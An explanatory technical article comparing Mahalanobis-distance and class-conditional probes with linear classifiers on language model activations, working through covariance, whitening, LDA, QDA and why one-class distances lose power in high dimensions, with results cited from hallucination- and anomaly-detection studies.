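# Mahalanobis and class-conditional Mahalanobis probes on language model activations, and why they can trail linear classifiers

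## Activations, probes and the Mahalanobis distance

A Mahalanobis probe classifies what a language model reads or writes using the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. To build one, researchers collect a reference set of examples and record the mean of their activations and how widely they spread in each direction. The probe scores a new example by its distance from the mean, measured in units of that spread. Researchers use these scores to look for hallucinations (fluent but false output), inputs unlike the training data, and behaviour that departs from a trusted baseline. The usual alternative is a linear classifier, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold.

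### Activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of d numbers called the activation, or hidden state. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the activation as the sum of the token's input embedding (the vector that stands for the token before any processing) and the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to the chosen layer.

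The size d is fixed for a given model. It is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B, three open models that recur in this literature. *Grounding Probes* (2026), a paper on hallucination detection, lists 2,048 dimensions for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 5,120 for the 14-billion one. Building a probe also requires choosing a layer, often one near the middle. Sadeghi and Becker chose a relative depth of about 0.44 in advance.

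A text of 200 tokens has 200 activations at each layer, but most simple probes need a single vector. One common way to get that vector is to keep only the last token's activation, the only one that can depend on the whole text, because these models process text from left to right. The other is to average the activations over tokens. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), which trains a classifier to tell human-written from machine-written text, averages so that the vector has the same dimension regardless of text length.

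The choice of tokens to average also matters. *Grounding Probes* averages only the tokens of the model's response. Its reasoning is that faithful and unfaithful responses about the same passage share the passage and question tokens, so those positions cannot separate the two kinds of response.

### Probes and how to test them

A probe is a small classifier or scoring rule fitted to the activations of a model whose own weights stay frozen. Probes are appealing partly because they cost little to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The monitored model already produces the activations, so the only added cost is the probe, whereas running a second language model on every request could double the cost. Google DeepMind has deployed probes of this sort in Gemini.

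The other use is scientific. If a simple probe can recover a property from the activations, the model represents that property in some accessible form. Simplicity helps here because, as *Grounding Probes* argues, a linear probe recovers only what the activations already encode linearly, while a probe with several layers might compute the answer itself.

A probe with thousands of adjustable weights can fit its training examples perfectly and still be useless, so researchers test it on held-out examples. The split has to keep related items together. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, pairs each question with several true and false answers, so splitting the answers at random would put the same question in both the training and test sets. Kramár and colleagues share no prompts between their training, validation and test sets, and also draw the test prompts from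 different distributions, such as much longer conversations.

The usual measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. *Detection Without Correction* (2026), another hallucination study, uses AUROC because it doesn't require choosing a threshold and remains reliable when one class is much rarer than the other. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a distance and its square get the same value, and two probes can have equal AUROC but need very different thresholds in use.

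For linear scores there is a handy formula. Write δ for the difference between the two class means and Σ_W for the average of the two classes' covariance matrices (defined below). A direction w then has the signal-to-noise ratio

SNR(w) = w·δ / √(wᵀ Σ_W w),

which is the gap between the average scores of the two classes divided by the typical spread of scores within a class. If the scores in each class follow a Gaussian (a bell curve), then AUROC = Φ(SNR/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, restate this textbook result and find that it fits real activations well. A ratio of 1 gives an AUROC of 0.76, a ratio of 2 gives 0.92, and a ratio of 3 gives 0.98. At the top of the scale, then, a small difference in AUROC can stand for a sizeable difference in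 separation.

### Covariance and whitening

Take n activations x₁, …, xₙ. Their mean μ is the vector of coordinate averages. Their covariance matrix is

Σ = (1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)(xᵢ − μ)ᵀ,

where the symbol with the subscript i is a sum over examples. The matrix has d rows and d columns. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the entries off the diagonal record how far pairs of coordinates rise and fall together.

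We can measure the spread of activations along any direction, not just the coordinate axes. For a vector u of length 1, the variance of the projections u·x is uᵀ Σ u. Every covariance matrix has d mutually perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d, and the projections onto them are uncorrelated. The eigenvalue λⱼ is the variance along vⱼ. A cloud of activations is thus roughly an ellipsoid whose axes lie along the eigenvectors and have lengths proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues.

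The sum of the eigenvalues divided by d is the average variance per dimension, which differs greatly between models. Sadeghi and Becker measured it within classes, at one layer per model, and found about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. Over all the dimensions, two activations of the same class are therefore typically about 9 units apart in Llama and several thousand apart in Gemma, so a Euclidean distance of 10 is ordinary in Llama but negligible in Gemma.

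With labelled data, one can compute either the total covariance, which measures every example from the overall mean, or the within-class covariance, which measures each example from the mean of its own class. For two classes of equal size, Ying and colleagues give the relation Σ_total = Σ_W + ¼ δδᵀ, where δ is the difference between the class means.

Whitening removes the unevenness by replacing each activation x with z = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ). This centres the cloud and divides the component along each eigenvector by √λⱼ, without rotating the axes. The whitened activations have the identity matrix as their covariance, so the ellipsoid becomes a ball. Many pipelines routinely do a weaker version of this when they standardise the data, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. That gives the coordinates equal variance but leaves the correlations between them in place.

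### The Mahalanobis distance

The squared Mahalanobis distance of an activation x from a mean μ is

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis introduced this distance in 1936. He developed it while trying to judge the similarity of skulls from their measurements.

It is ordinary Euclidean distance after whitening. The squared length of the whitened vector is zᵀz = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ^(−1/2) Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ), and the two half-powers multiply to Σ⁻¹, which gives D² back. Along the eigenvectors the formula becomes a plain sum:

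D² = Σⱼ (vⱼ·(x − μ))² / λⱼ.

Suppose a cloud has variance 100 along one axis and variance 1 along another. A point 10 units from the mean along the wide axis is one standard deviation away, so D = 1. A point at the same Euclidean distance along the narrow axis has D = 10. Dividing by the eigenvalues also cancels differences in scale between models, since multiplying every activation by a constant leaves D unchanged. The formula works only if every eigenvalue is positive, which is not the case when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

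One can turn the distance into a probe by fitting μ and Σ to a reference set and using D or D² as the score. *LPDS* (2026), a study of how robustly models reason, uses a model's correct answers to variations of a problem as the reference set. It measures how far a new answer's averaged activation lies from this set, at a layer roughly two thirds of the way through the model. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) treats a large distance from the training examples as a sign of uncertainty. These are one-class scores because the fit uses no examples of the other class. With labels for both classes, one can instead combine the distances to the two class means into a class-conditional score.

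The definition of a Mahalanobis probe has to include whether it averages over tokens before or after taking the distance. The order doesn't matter for the mean-pooled linear probe of Kramár and colleagues, because the average of the separate tokens' scores w·x equals the score of their average activation. With squared distances, the average of the tokens' D² values is larger than the D² of their average activation unless all the tokens have the same activation.

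### Two linear comparators

A linear probe scores an activation by w·x + b, and linear probes differ in how they arrive at the direction w.

The difference-in-means probe sets w = δ, the mean of one class minus the mean of the other. This requires no optimisation or matrix inversion. But the probe ignores how widely the examples scatter along δ, so the scores of two classes with well-separated means can still overlap badly.

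Logistic regression chooses w and b by minimising an error measure over all the training examples. It converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−(w·x + b))), and with labels yᵢ equal to +1 or −1 it minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + α‖w‖².

Each term of the sum is close to zero when an example is well on the correct side of the boundary, and grows roughly in proportion to its distance from the boundary when it is on the wrong side. The last term is the L2 penalty, α times the squared length of w. With more dimensions than examples, some direction will almost always separate the training classes perfectly, and without a penalty the weights would grow without limit. Sadeghi and Becker note that when the classes are separable, the direction of w approaches the one with the widest margin between them as the penalty shrinks to zero.

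Software often sets the penalty's strength through its inverse, C, so a small C means a strong penalty. A stronger penalty improved the logistic hallucination probes that Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) tested in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*. Across three instruction-tuned models, each probed at its best layer, mean AUROC rose from 0.935 at C = 1 to 0.957 at C = 0.001.

The L2 penalty also makes a probe on raw activations favour directions in which the data vary a lot, even though the fit doesn't compute a covariance matrix. After whitening, a direction w must become v = Σ^(1/2) w to give the same scores up to a constant. The penalty ‖w‖² then equals Σⱼ vⱼ²/λⱼ, where λⱼ is the variance along the jth eigenvector of the covariance and vⱼ is the component of v along it. A given spread of scores therefore incurs a larger penalty when it comes from a low-variance direction. *Whitening Improves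 Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) works through this change of variables and shows that whitening before the fit removes the disadvantage for low-variance directions.

The gap between logistic regression and difference-in-means varies a good deal. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) argues that logistic regression can find a better direction when the line between the class means isn't the best one for separating the classes. Lee and colleagues' hallucination data support this, with a mean AUROC of 0.952 for penalised logistic regression and 0.834 for projection onto δ. But on medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports 0.721 for logistic regression and 0.724 for difference-in-means, averaged over four models and several styles of writing.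 The meaning of "worse than a linear probe" can therefore depend heavily on which linear probe is used.

### The puzzle

A difference-in-means probe for Llama-3.1-8B stores 4,096 weights. A Mahalanobis probe stores a mean of the same length plus a covariance matrix with about 8.4 million distinct entries. Despite this fuller description of the data, methods built on the covariance matrix do worse than penalised logistic regression in some published comparisons.

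Lee and colleagues report the clearest numbers, from three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets. Logistic regression reached a mean AUROC of 0.952. Linear discriminant analysis, which combines δ with the inverse of the within-class covariance, reached 0.920 even with a stabilised covariance estimate. Whitening the activations before fitting logistic regression lowered its mean AUROC to 0.790. Neither linear discriminant analysis nor whitened logistic regression is a Mahalanobis distance score, but both depend on inverting a covariance matrix, as the distance does.

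There is less direct evidence on the Mahalanobis distance itself. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, fitted one-class Mahalanobis scores to activations from trusted examples and used them to flag cases where a model had switched to a faulty rule of thumb. Mean AUROC was 0.816 for Mistral-7B and 0.741 for Llama-3.1-8B. Linear probes score well above this on hallucinations, but the gap doesn't show that the Mahalanobis method is worse, because the tasks differ and these detectors were fitted without labelled anomalies.

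Some results favour adjusting for covariance. Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the mean difference by a regularised within-class covariance and obtained AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on truthfulness and sentiment, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the unadjusted difference. They did not compare it with a trained logistic probe. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) compared discriminant analysis using a stabilised covariance with a tuned linear probe, with only a few labelled examples per class. On embeddings from E5-Mistral, a text-embedding model derived from Mistral-7B, discriminant analysis beat the tuned probe in all 16 settings, by 3.1 points on average. On embeddings from BGE-large, it did worse in all 16 settings than a rule that picks the nearest class mean.

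Whatever causes the deficit is therefore not present in every setting. Mahalanobis probes may trail because the distance ignores the difference between the classes, because the covariance matrix is estimated from too few samples to be reliable, or because the activations do not follow the Gaussian distribution that the method assumes.

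## How distances to class means become a classifier

A Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an activation is relative to one reference set. To choose between two classes, such as true and false statements, a probe needs both class means. Some probes subtract one class's distance from the other's, which produces a linear classifier. Others keep the smaller distance, which produces a detector of unfamiliar inputs, even though both kinds can use the same means and covariance matrix.

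### The one-class score

To fit a one-class score, a researcher computes μ and Σ from the reference set's activations and scores each new activation by its D². The researcher then sets a threshold, such as the 95th percentile of D² on held-out reference examples, and flags any activation that scores above it.

Each of the d whitened coordinates has variance 1 and adds 1 to D² on average, so D² averages about d over the reference examples. A score of 4,000 is therefore ordinary in Llama-3.1-8B, where d is 4,096. If the reference set holds true statements, a false statement gets a high score only when its activation lies in a region where activations of true statements are rare.

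### The smallest distance to any class mean

The best-known class-conditional score comes from image recognition. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, wanted to detect images unlike anything in a classifier's training data. (This is a different group from Lee, Seo and Lim, who ran the hallucination study.) They took a trained network, recorded the activations in its second-to-last layer and computed one mean μ_c for each of the C classes. They then computed a single covariance matrix for all the classes:

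Σ = (1/N) Σ_c Σ_{i in c} (xᵢ − μ_c)(xᵢ − μ_c)ᵀ,

where N is the total number of training examples. The score is the squared distance to the closest class mean,

D²_min(x) = min_c (x − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_c).

The paper uses the negative of this quantity, so that a high value means a familiar input.

The shared matrix, called the tied covariance, is the within-class covariance defined earlier. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes it as the average of the class covariances, weighted by class size. Researchers tie the covariance mainly because data is limited. According to *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022), a single class usually has too few examples to estimate its own covariance matrix well.

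Using the total covariance by mistake in place of the tied covariance Σ distorts the distances between classes but can leave the ranking of examples intact. For two classes of equal size, the total covariance is Σ + ¼δδᵀ, where δ = μ₁ − μ₀ is the difference between the class means. Its inverse, applied to δ, gives Σ⁻¹δ divided by 1 + Δ²/4, where Δ² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is the squared separation between the classes. The direction is unchanged, so a linear score built from it ranks examples the same way. However, the squared separation falls from Δ² to Δ²/(1 + Δ²/4), which can never exceed 4, so the two class means never appear more than 2 units apart, however well separated the classes are.

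The minimum-distance score alone beat a simple baseline but not the strongest existing method. Kimin Lee and colleagues tested it on a ResNet (a standard image network) trained on the ten object categories of CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images. The score reached an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.899 for the network's own highest class probability and 0.967 for ODIN, an earlier method that rescales those probabilities and slightly perturbs the input.

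Two additions raised the Mahalanobis AUROC to 0.991. One shifts each image slightly to reduce its distance, which helps separate familiar from unfamiliar images. The other combines the distances from several layers in a weighted sum. The weights came from a logistic regression trained on 1,000 familiar and 1,000 unfamiliar images, so this detector was fitted using labelled examples of what it was meant to detect. When the researchers tuned it instead on images altered to fool the classifier, AUROC fell to 0.955. That was still higher than ODIN's, which fell to 0.865 under the same conditions.

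Zabolotnyi, Makarov and colleagues (2025) later applied the same score to language models in *ALIEN*. They fine-tuned the models to classify texts and used the distance to the nearest class mean as a baseline for predicting when a model's answer would be wrong. The classes are the task's labels, such as positive and negative film reviews, rather than "correct" and "incorrect", so the distance is computed without direct information about which answers are correct.

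### Subtracting the distances gives a linear classifier

With labels for two classes, a researcher can fit the two means and the tied covariance exactly as above but score an activation by D₀² − D₁², its squared distance from the first mean minus its squared distance from the second. A positive value means that x is closer to μ₁. Expanding each distance gives

D_k² = xᵀΣ⁻¹x − 2μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹x + μ_kᵀΣ⁻¹μ_k.

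The first term is quadratic in x but does not involve the class mean. It is identical for the two classes, so it cancels in the subtraction:

D₀² − D₁² = 2δᵀΣ⁻¹x + (μ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₀ − μ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₁).

The bracket is constant, so this Mahalanobis score has the form w·x + b, with w = 2Σ⁻¹δ, and is therefore a linear probe. It is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which dates back to Ronald Fisher in 1936.

LDA also follows from a probability model. Suppose that each class is Gaussian with covariance Σ, and that the classes make up shares π₀ and π₁ of the data. Bayes' rule then gives

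log [P(class 1 | x) / P(class 0 | x)] = ½(D₀² − D₁²) + log(π₁/π₀).

The scikit-learn documentation page *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* describes LDA as choosing the class whose mean is nearest in Mahalanobis distance, with an adjustment for how common each class is. The adjustment moves the threshold but does not change the ranking of examples, so it does not affect AUROC.

The cancellation also saves computation. Evaluating a distance directly in 4,096 dimensions takes about 17 million multiplications, while w·x takes 4,096. The cancellation doesn't apply to the minimum-distance score, which Zabolotnyi and colleagues timed at about 7.5 seconds per batch on a LLaMA model, compared with 0.03 milliseconds for a linear probe.

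With more than two classes, the same algebra gives each class a linear score with weights Σ⁻¹μ_c. Kimin Lee and colleagues noticed that the resulting class probabilities have the same form as a softmax classifier, the linear layer at the end of most neural networks, and suggested that a trained network's activations might therefore be Gaussian within each class. Gaussian classes with a tied covariance do produce softmax probabilities, but so do many other distributions, such as any common density multiplied by a factor exp(w_c·x) for each class and then rescaled. As evidence, they reported that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean was as accurate as using the softmax layer. This shows that the nearest-mean rule works on those activations, but not that the activations are Gaussian.

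They also compared the two classifiers in a setting where new classes arrive one at a time. The Mahalanobis classifier needs only the mean of each new class and an update to the covariance. A softmax layer has to be retrained, and in this comparison it could keep only as many old examples as would fit in the same amount of memory. The network was first trained on half of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. After the other half had been added, the Mahalanobis classifier scored 40.0% on a measure that balances accuracy on old and new classes, compared with 32.7% for the softmax layer. Both classifiers are linear in the activations, so the gap came from how each one obtained its weights and what each one kept in memory.

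### A worked example in two dimensions

Take two classes with means (0, 0) and (2, 0). In both, each coordinate has variance 1 and the correlation between the coordinates is 0.8. Only the first coordinate differs between the classes on average. The inverse covariance is

Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.36) × [1, −0.8; −0.8, 1],

where the semicolon separates the rows.

The point (1.5, 1.5) has a Euclidean distance of 2.12 from the first mean and 1.58 from the second, so a Euclidean rule assigns it to the second class. Its squared Mahalanobis distances are 2.5 and 10.3, respectively, so a Mahalanobis rule assigns it to the first. Because the coordinates usually rise and fall together, a member of the first class could easily have both coordinates at 1.5. A member of the second class at that point would have a first coordinate below the class average and a second coordinate well above it, which is rare when the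 correlation is 0.8.

The LDA direction, leaving out the factor of 2, is Σ⁻¹δ = (5.56, −4.44). The second coordinate has the same mean in both classes, but it gets a large weight because it cancels noise in the first. The weights are proportional to (1, −0.8), so the probe computes a multiple of x₁ − 0.8x₂, which removes the part of x₁ that could be predicted from x₂. The class means are still 2 apart on x₁ − 0.8x₂, but its standard deviation within a class is 0.6 instead of 1.

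Projecting onto Σ⁻¹δ instead of δ thus raises the signal-to-noise ratio from 2 to 2/0.6 = 3.33, which equals the class separation Δ. If the classes are Gaussian, AUROC rises from 0.92 to 0.99. No linear direction w does better, because its ratio is at most Δ.

All this assumes the researcher knows the true covariance. For a real language model, the researcher has to estimate millions of covariances from data, and any errors in those estimates directly affect the weights.

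### Why the smallest distance does not separate the classes

In the two-dimensional example, one can rewrite the squared distances as

D_k² = (x₁ − 0.8x₂ − m_k)²/0.36 + x₂²,

where m₀ = 0 and m₁ = 2. The term x₂² is the same for both classes. Subtraction removes it, and the minimum keeps it. Four points show the consequences:

| Point | D₀² | D₁² | Difference D₀² − D₁² | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
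| (2, 0), the second mean | 11.1 | 0 | 11.1 | 0 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 10.3 | −7.8 | 2.5 |
| (1, 0), midway between the means | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 |
| (10, 10) | 111.1 | 100 | 11.1 | 100 |

LDA gives the point (10, 10) the same score as the second class mean, which means a probability of more than 99% that it belongs to the second class. But the point is 10 standardised units from the nearer mean, and this large minimum distance shows that it resembles neither class. Kimin Lee and colleagues gave this as a reason to prefer distances over class probabilities, which can be very high for inputs far from the training data.

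The minimum-distance score has the opposite problem at the midpoint. This point is maximally ambiguous, and LDA correctly gives it a score of 0. But its smallest squared distance is 2.8, only a little above the average of 2 for class members in two dimensions, so the point looks ordinary by that score. Distance-based scores are good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a software library of uncertainty measures for language models, warns that they can miss ambiguous inputs of a familiar kind.

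If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the minimum distance separates them with an AUROC of only 0.5. Reflecting every point through the midpoint between the means, so that (1.5, 1.5) becomes (0.5, −1.5), swaps D₀² with D₁² and leaves the smaller of them unchanged. The same reflection maps each class's distribution onto the other's, so the minimum distance has the same distribution in both classes. The difference between the distances reaches an AUROC of 0.99 on the same data, with the same means and covariance.

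In high dimensions, the part of the squared distance shared by all classes becomes very large. According to the scikit-learn documentation, after whitening, the directions outside the subspace containing the class means contribute equally to the distance from every class. Two means define a line, so with two classes and 4,096-dimensional activations, the LDA score depends only on the position along that line. The minimum distance also includes the squared deviations along the other 4,095 directions.

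*ALIEN* describes the minimum-distance score as close to a linear layer followed by a soft minimum. The exact expression is

D²_min(x) = xᵀΣ⁻¹x + min_c (−2μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹x + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c).

The second part is a linear layer followed by a minimum, but the comparison leaves out xᵀΣ⁻¹x. Without that term, the score would lose most of its ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Results from Zabolotnyi and colleagues suggest that the class means can matter very little. They tested both the distance to class means and the distance to the mean of all the training data, ignoring class. For one of their models, the two distances had identical AUROCs to three decimal places in predicting errors on film reviews (0.654 for both), grammaticality judgements and emotion labels.

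A variant called relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance from such an overall mean, which removes much of the shared part.

### The covariance-corrected mass-mean probe

LDA also appears in research on language models under another name. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied how the LLaMA-2 models represent the truth of simple statements, such as whether a named city is in a named country. They used the term mass-mean probe for the difference-in-means probe. They then proposed a corrected version for test examples drawn from the same distribution as the training data:

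p(x) = σ(δᵀΣ⁻¹x),

where σ is the function that logistic regression uses to turn a score into a probability.

To compute Σ, Marks and Tegmark subtracted the mean of its class from each true or false statement, then took the covariance of all the results together. This is the tied covariance, and they note that the corrected probe coincides with LDA. They also centre their activations and use no bias term. When the classes are the same size, the centre is the midpoint between the class means, so the probe matches LDA in its threshold as well as its direction, and δᵀΣ⁻¹x is exactly ½(D₀² − D₁²). The probe's probability is then the one that Bayes' rule gives for two equally common Gaussian classes.

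An appendix explains the correction through whitening. If W = Σ^(−1/2), then δᵀΣ⁻¹x = (Wδ)·(Wx), so the corrected probe is an ordinary difference-in-means probe on whitened activations. Another appendix uses whitening to show that logistic regression would find the same direction given unlimited data and Gaussian classes with the same covariance. Whitening turns both classes into round clouds of equal size, so by symmetry the best direction is along the line between their means. In the original coordinates, that direction is Σ⁻¹δ.

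Marks and Tegmark also kept the uncorrected δ because they wanted both to classify statements and to find the direction the model uses to represent truth. Tilting the probe direction to cancel interference from other features helps with classification, but it might lead away from the direction the model uses. They tested this by adding probe directions to the model's activations and checking whether the model then labeled false statements as true. The mass-mean direction had a stronger effect than the logistic regression direction in most conditions. In LLaMA-2-13B, with probes trained on the city statements, adding the mass-mean direction closed 77% of the gap between the model's responses to false and true statements, compared with 13% for the logistic regression direction.

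They also went back to the plain δ when testing on a different dataset, since Σ describes correlations in the training data that may not hold elsewhere. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the correlation of 0.8 disappears at test time while the means and variances stay the same. The weights (1, −0.8) now add noise from the second coordinate instead of cancelling it, and AUROC drops from 0.99 to 0.87, while the uncorrected δ stays at 0.92. If the correlation reverses to −0.8, the corrected probe falls to 0.80.

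### When each class has its own covariance

The cancellation depends on both classes having the same Σ. With a separate matrix for each class, the log of the probability ratio becomes

½(D₀² − D₁²) + ½ log(|Σ₀|/|Σ₁|) + log(π₁/π₀),

where each distance now uses the covariance of its own class and |Σ_k| is the determinant, the product of the eigenvalues. The difference between the distances includes the term xᵀ(Σ₀⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹)x, which no longer vanishes, so the boundary between the classes can be curved. This is quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA). It can separate two classes with the same mean if one is more spread out than the other, which no linear probe can do when both are Gaussian.

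The determinants correct for a bias towards the wider class. Suppose that both classes have mean 0 in one dimension, with variances 1 and 100. Every point except 0 has a smaller Mahalanobis distance to the wide class, because its squared deviation is divided by 100 instead of 1. A rule that compared only distances would therefore never choose the narrow class. Adding log 100 ≈ 4.6 to the wide class's squared distance assigns points within about 2.2 of 0 to the narrow class.

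A small difference in spread has a large effect when it accumulates over thousands of dimensions. Suppose two classes in 4,096 dimensions have nearly equal means, but the second has 10% more variance in every direction. A typical member of the first class has a squared distance of 4,096 from its own class and about 3,724 from the other, so choosing the smaller distance misclassifies it. Adding the difference in log-determinants, about 390, raises the second figure to about 4,114 and corrects the classification.

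For this reason, *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) argues that a detector without a tied covariance should use the full log-likelihood instead of the Mahalanobis distance. The effect of omitting the log-determinants depends on the score. If the score is the difference between two classes' distances, the log-determinants only add a constant, so omitting them shifts the correct threshold but doesn't change the AUROC. If the score is the minimum distance over classes, the log-determinants affect which class counts as nearest, so omitting them can change the ranking too.

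### Three comparisons under one name

A reported gap between "Mahalanobis" and "linear" can refer to at least three different comparisons. One is between a trained linear probe and a one-class or minimum-distance score. These methods measure different things and usually learn from different data. If a supervised probe beats a detector fitted without labelled anomalies, some of its advantage may come from the labels.

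LDA and logistic regression are both linear probes, with the same number of weights and the same possible boundaries. With a suitably stabilised covariance, LDA is even equivalent to ridge regression, a penalised linear fit to the labels. The gap that Lee, Seo and Lim found between LDA and logistic regression on hallucinations must therefore have come from how the two methods fit their weights, not from the shape of the boundary. The fit depends on the sample size, the regularisation and how far the activations depart from the Gaussian model.

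QDA can represent every linear boundary as well as curved ones, so if it does worse than a linear probe, the likely reasons are that each class's covariance is poorly estimated or that the classes are not Gaussian.

LDA and QDA use the difference between the classes directly, so only Mahalanobis probes that use one-class or minimum-distance scores could fail because they ignore it.

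## Why distance from one reference set can miss a class difference

A one-class Mahalanobis score can fail to distinguish two well-separated classes even when the researcher knows the reference mean and covariance exactly. The score adds up squared deviations in every direction. With thousands of dimensions, ordinary variation in the other directions can obscure the difference between the classes in the one direction that separates them.

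### The argument with a known covariance

Assume that the reference class is Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, and that the second class has the same covariance but a mean shifted by δ. Whiten the activations and rotate them so that the shift lies along the first coordinate. A reference example then has d independent standard Gaussian coordinates, and

D² = z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d².

Such a sum follows the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. Each squared coordinate has mean 1 and variance 2, so D² has mean d and variance 2d.

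In the second class, only the first coordinate changes, from z₁ to z₁ + Δ, where Δ is the class separation. Its square becomes z₁² + 2Δz₁ + Δ². The new terms add Δ² to the mean of D² and 4Δ² to its variance.

Subtracting the D² of a random reference example from that of a random member of the second class gives a difference with mean Δ² and variance 2d + (2d + 4Δ²). For large d this difference is close to Gaussian, which gives

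AUROC ≈ Φ(Δ² / √(4d + 4Δ²)).

A linear probe along Σ⁻¹δ uses only the first coordinate. Its AUROC is Φ(Δ/√2), whatever the number of dimensions.

Take d = 4,096, as in Llama-3.1-8B, and Δ = 3. The linear probe has an AUROC of 0.98. The average D² is 4,096 in the reference class and 4,105 in the second class, but within each class the standard deviation is about 91. The distance therefore has an AUROC of only 0.53. Other values show when it recovers:

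| Dimensions d | Separation Δ | Linear probe | One-class distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| 4,096 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| 4,096 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 4,096 | 17 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In 4,096 dimensions, the distance needs a separation of nearly 17 to match what the linear probe achieves at 3.

Squaring also discards the sign of each deviation, so a shift of −3 gets the same score as a shift of +3. This alone lowers AUROC only slightly. Scoring with only the square of the first coordinate would still give an AUROC of 0.97 at Δ = 3, so nearly all of the drop comes from the other 4,095 coordinates.

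*ICS for Multivariate Outlier Detection with Application to Quality Control* (Archimbaud, Nordhausen and Ruiz-Gazen, 2016) proves a version of this result for several clusters of outliers, again with every mean and covariance known. As the number of dimensions d grows, the average gap between an outlier's squared distance and a normal example's stays the same, while the standard deviation of the gap grows like 2√d. This implies that the probability that the outlier is farther away approaches one half, so the AUROC approaches chance, although the paper describes this probability as becoming small.

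### The price of not knowing the direction

If the shift might lie in any direction, no better score can avoid this loss without seeing the second class. *Detecting a Shift Is Not Enough* (Aimoldin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a given false alarm rate, a threshold on the squared length of the whitened vector has the highest possible worst-case detection rate, meaning its lowest detection rate over all directions is at least as high as any other test's.

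Even this best test works reliably only when Δ² is well above √d. In 256 dimensions, where √d is 16, a test with a 5% false alarm rate detects a shift of Δ² = 128 with probability 0.999. *High-Confidence Minimax Testing with Prescribed Errors* (2026) gives the same classical rule in terms of Δ, which has to grow like the fourth root of d. For d = 4,096 the fourth root is 8, and the table shows the distance only beginning to work at Δ = 8.

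The linear probe avoids this limit because it uses labels to find the direction that separates the classes. Changing the distance formula could not identify that direction without some other source of information about it.

A larger reference set can only bring the AUROC closer to 0.53, because the formula already assumes a perfect mean and covariance. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) includes a simulation that comes close to this limit. It drew 10,000 examples from each of two reference classes in 1,024 dimensions. The unfamiliar test points lay 8 standard deviations beyond the nearer class mean along the first coordinate and looked ordinary in the other 1,023.

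The first coordinate separated familiar from unfamiliar points completely, but the minimum distance had an AUROC of only 0.831. The formula for known parameters gives 0.834, so errors in the estimated covariance can explain very little of the failure.

Even a modest number of labelled examples of the second class helps. Suppose the covariance is known and a researcher estimates the shift as the difference between the whitened means of n examples per class. By a formula from Aimoldin and colleagues, about d/(d + κ) of the squared shift lies outside the estimated direction, where κ = nΔ²/2 in this case. With d = 4,096 and Δ = 3, a linear probe along the estimated direction would have an AUROC of about 0.75 with 100 examples per class and 0.94 with 1,000.

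### A difference in spread can help or reverse the score

So far both classes have had the same covariance, but small differences in variance also add up over thousands of directions. If the second class has the same mean as the reference but 5% more variance in every whitened direction, its average D² is about 205 higher. D² then separates the classes with an AUROC of 0.94, while every linear probe is at chance.

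With 5% less variance, the AUROC falls to 0.05, because members of the second class are usually closer to the reference mean than the reference examples are. Even 1% less variance in every direction can outweigh a real shift. At Δ = 3, it lowers the distance's AUROC to 0.40, although a linear probe still reaches 0.98.

Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, found this kind of reversal in Qwen3-0.6B. The study used nine features that describe how activations change from layer to layer, rather than the activations themselves. The score was the Mahalanobis distance from the mean of a reference set of ordinary text. On hateful tweets, after matching the two groups for length, the distance had an AUROC of 0.444. A logistic classifier trained on labeled examples with the same nine features reached 0.644.

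Nine features are too few for dilution to explain much of this gap. Saghir instead splits the average squared distance of a group into two parts:

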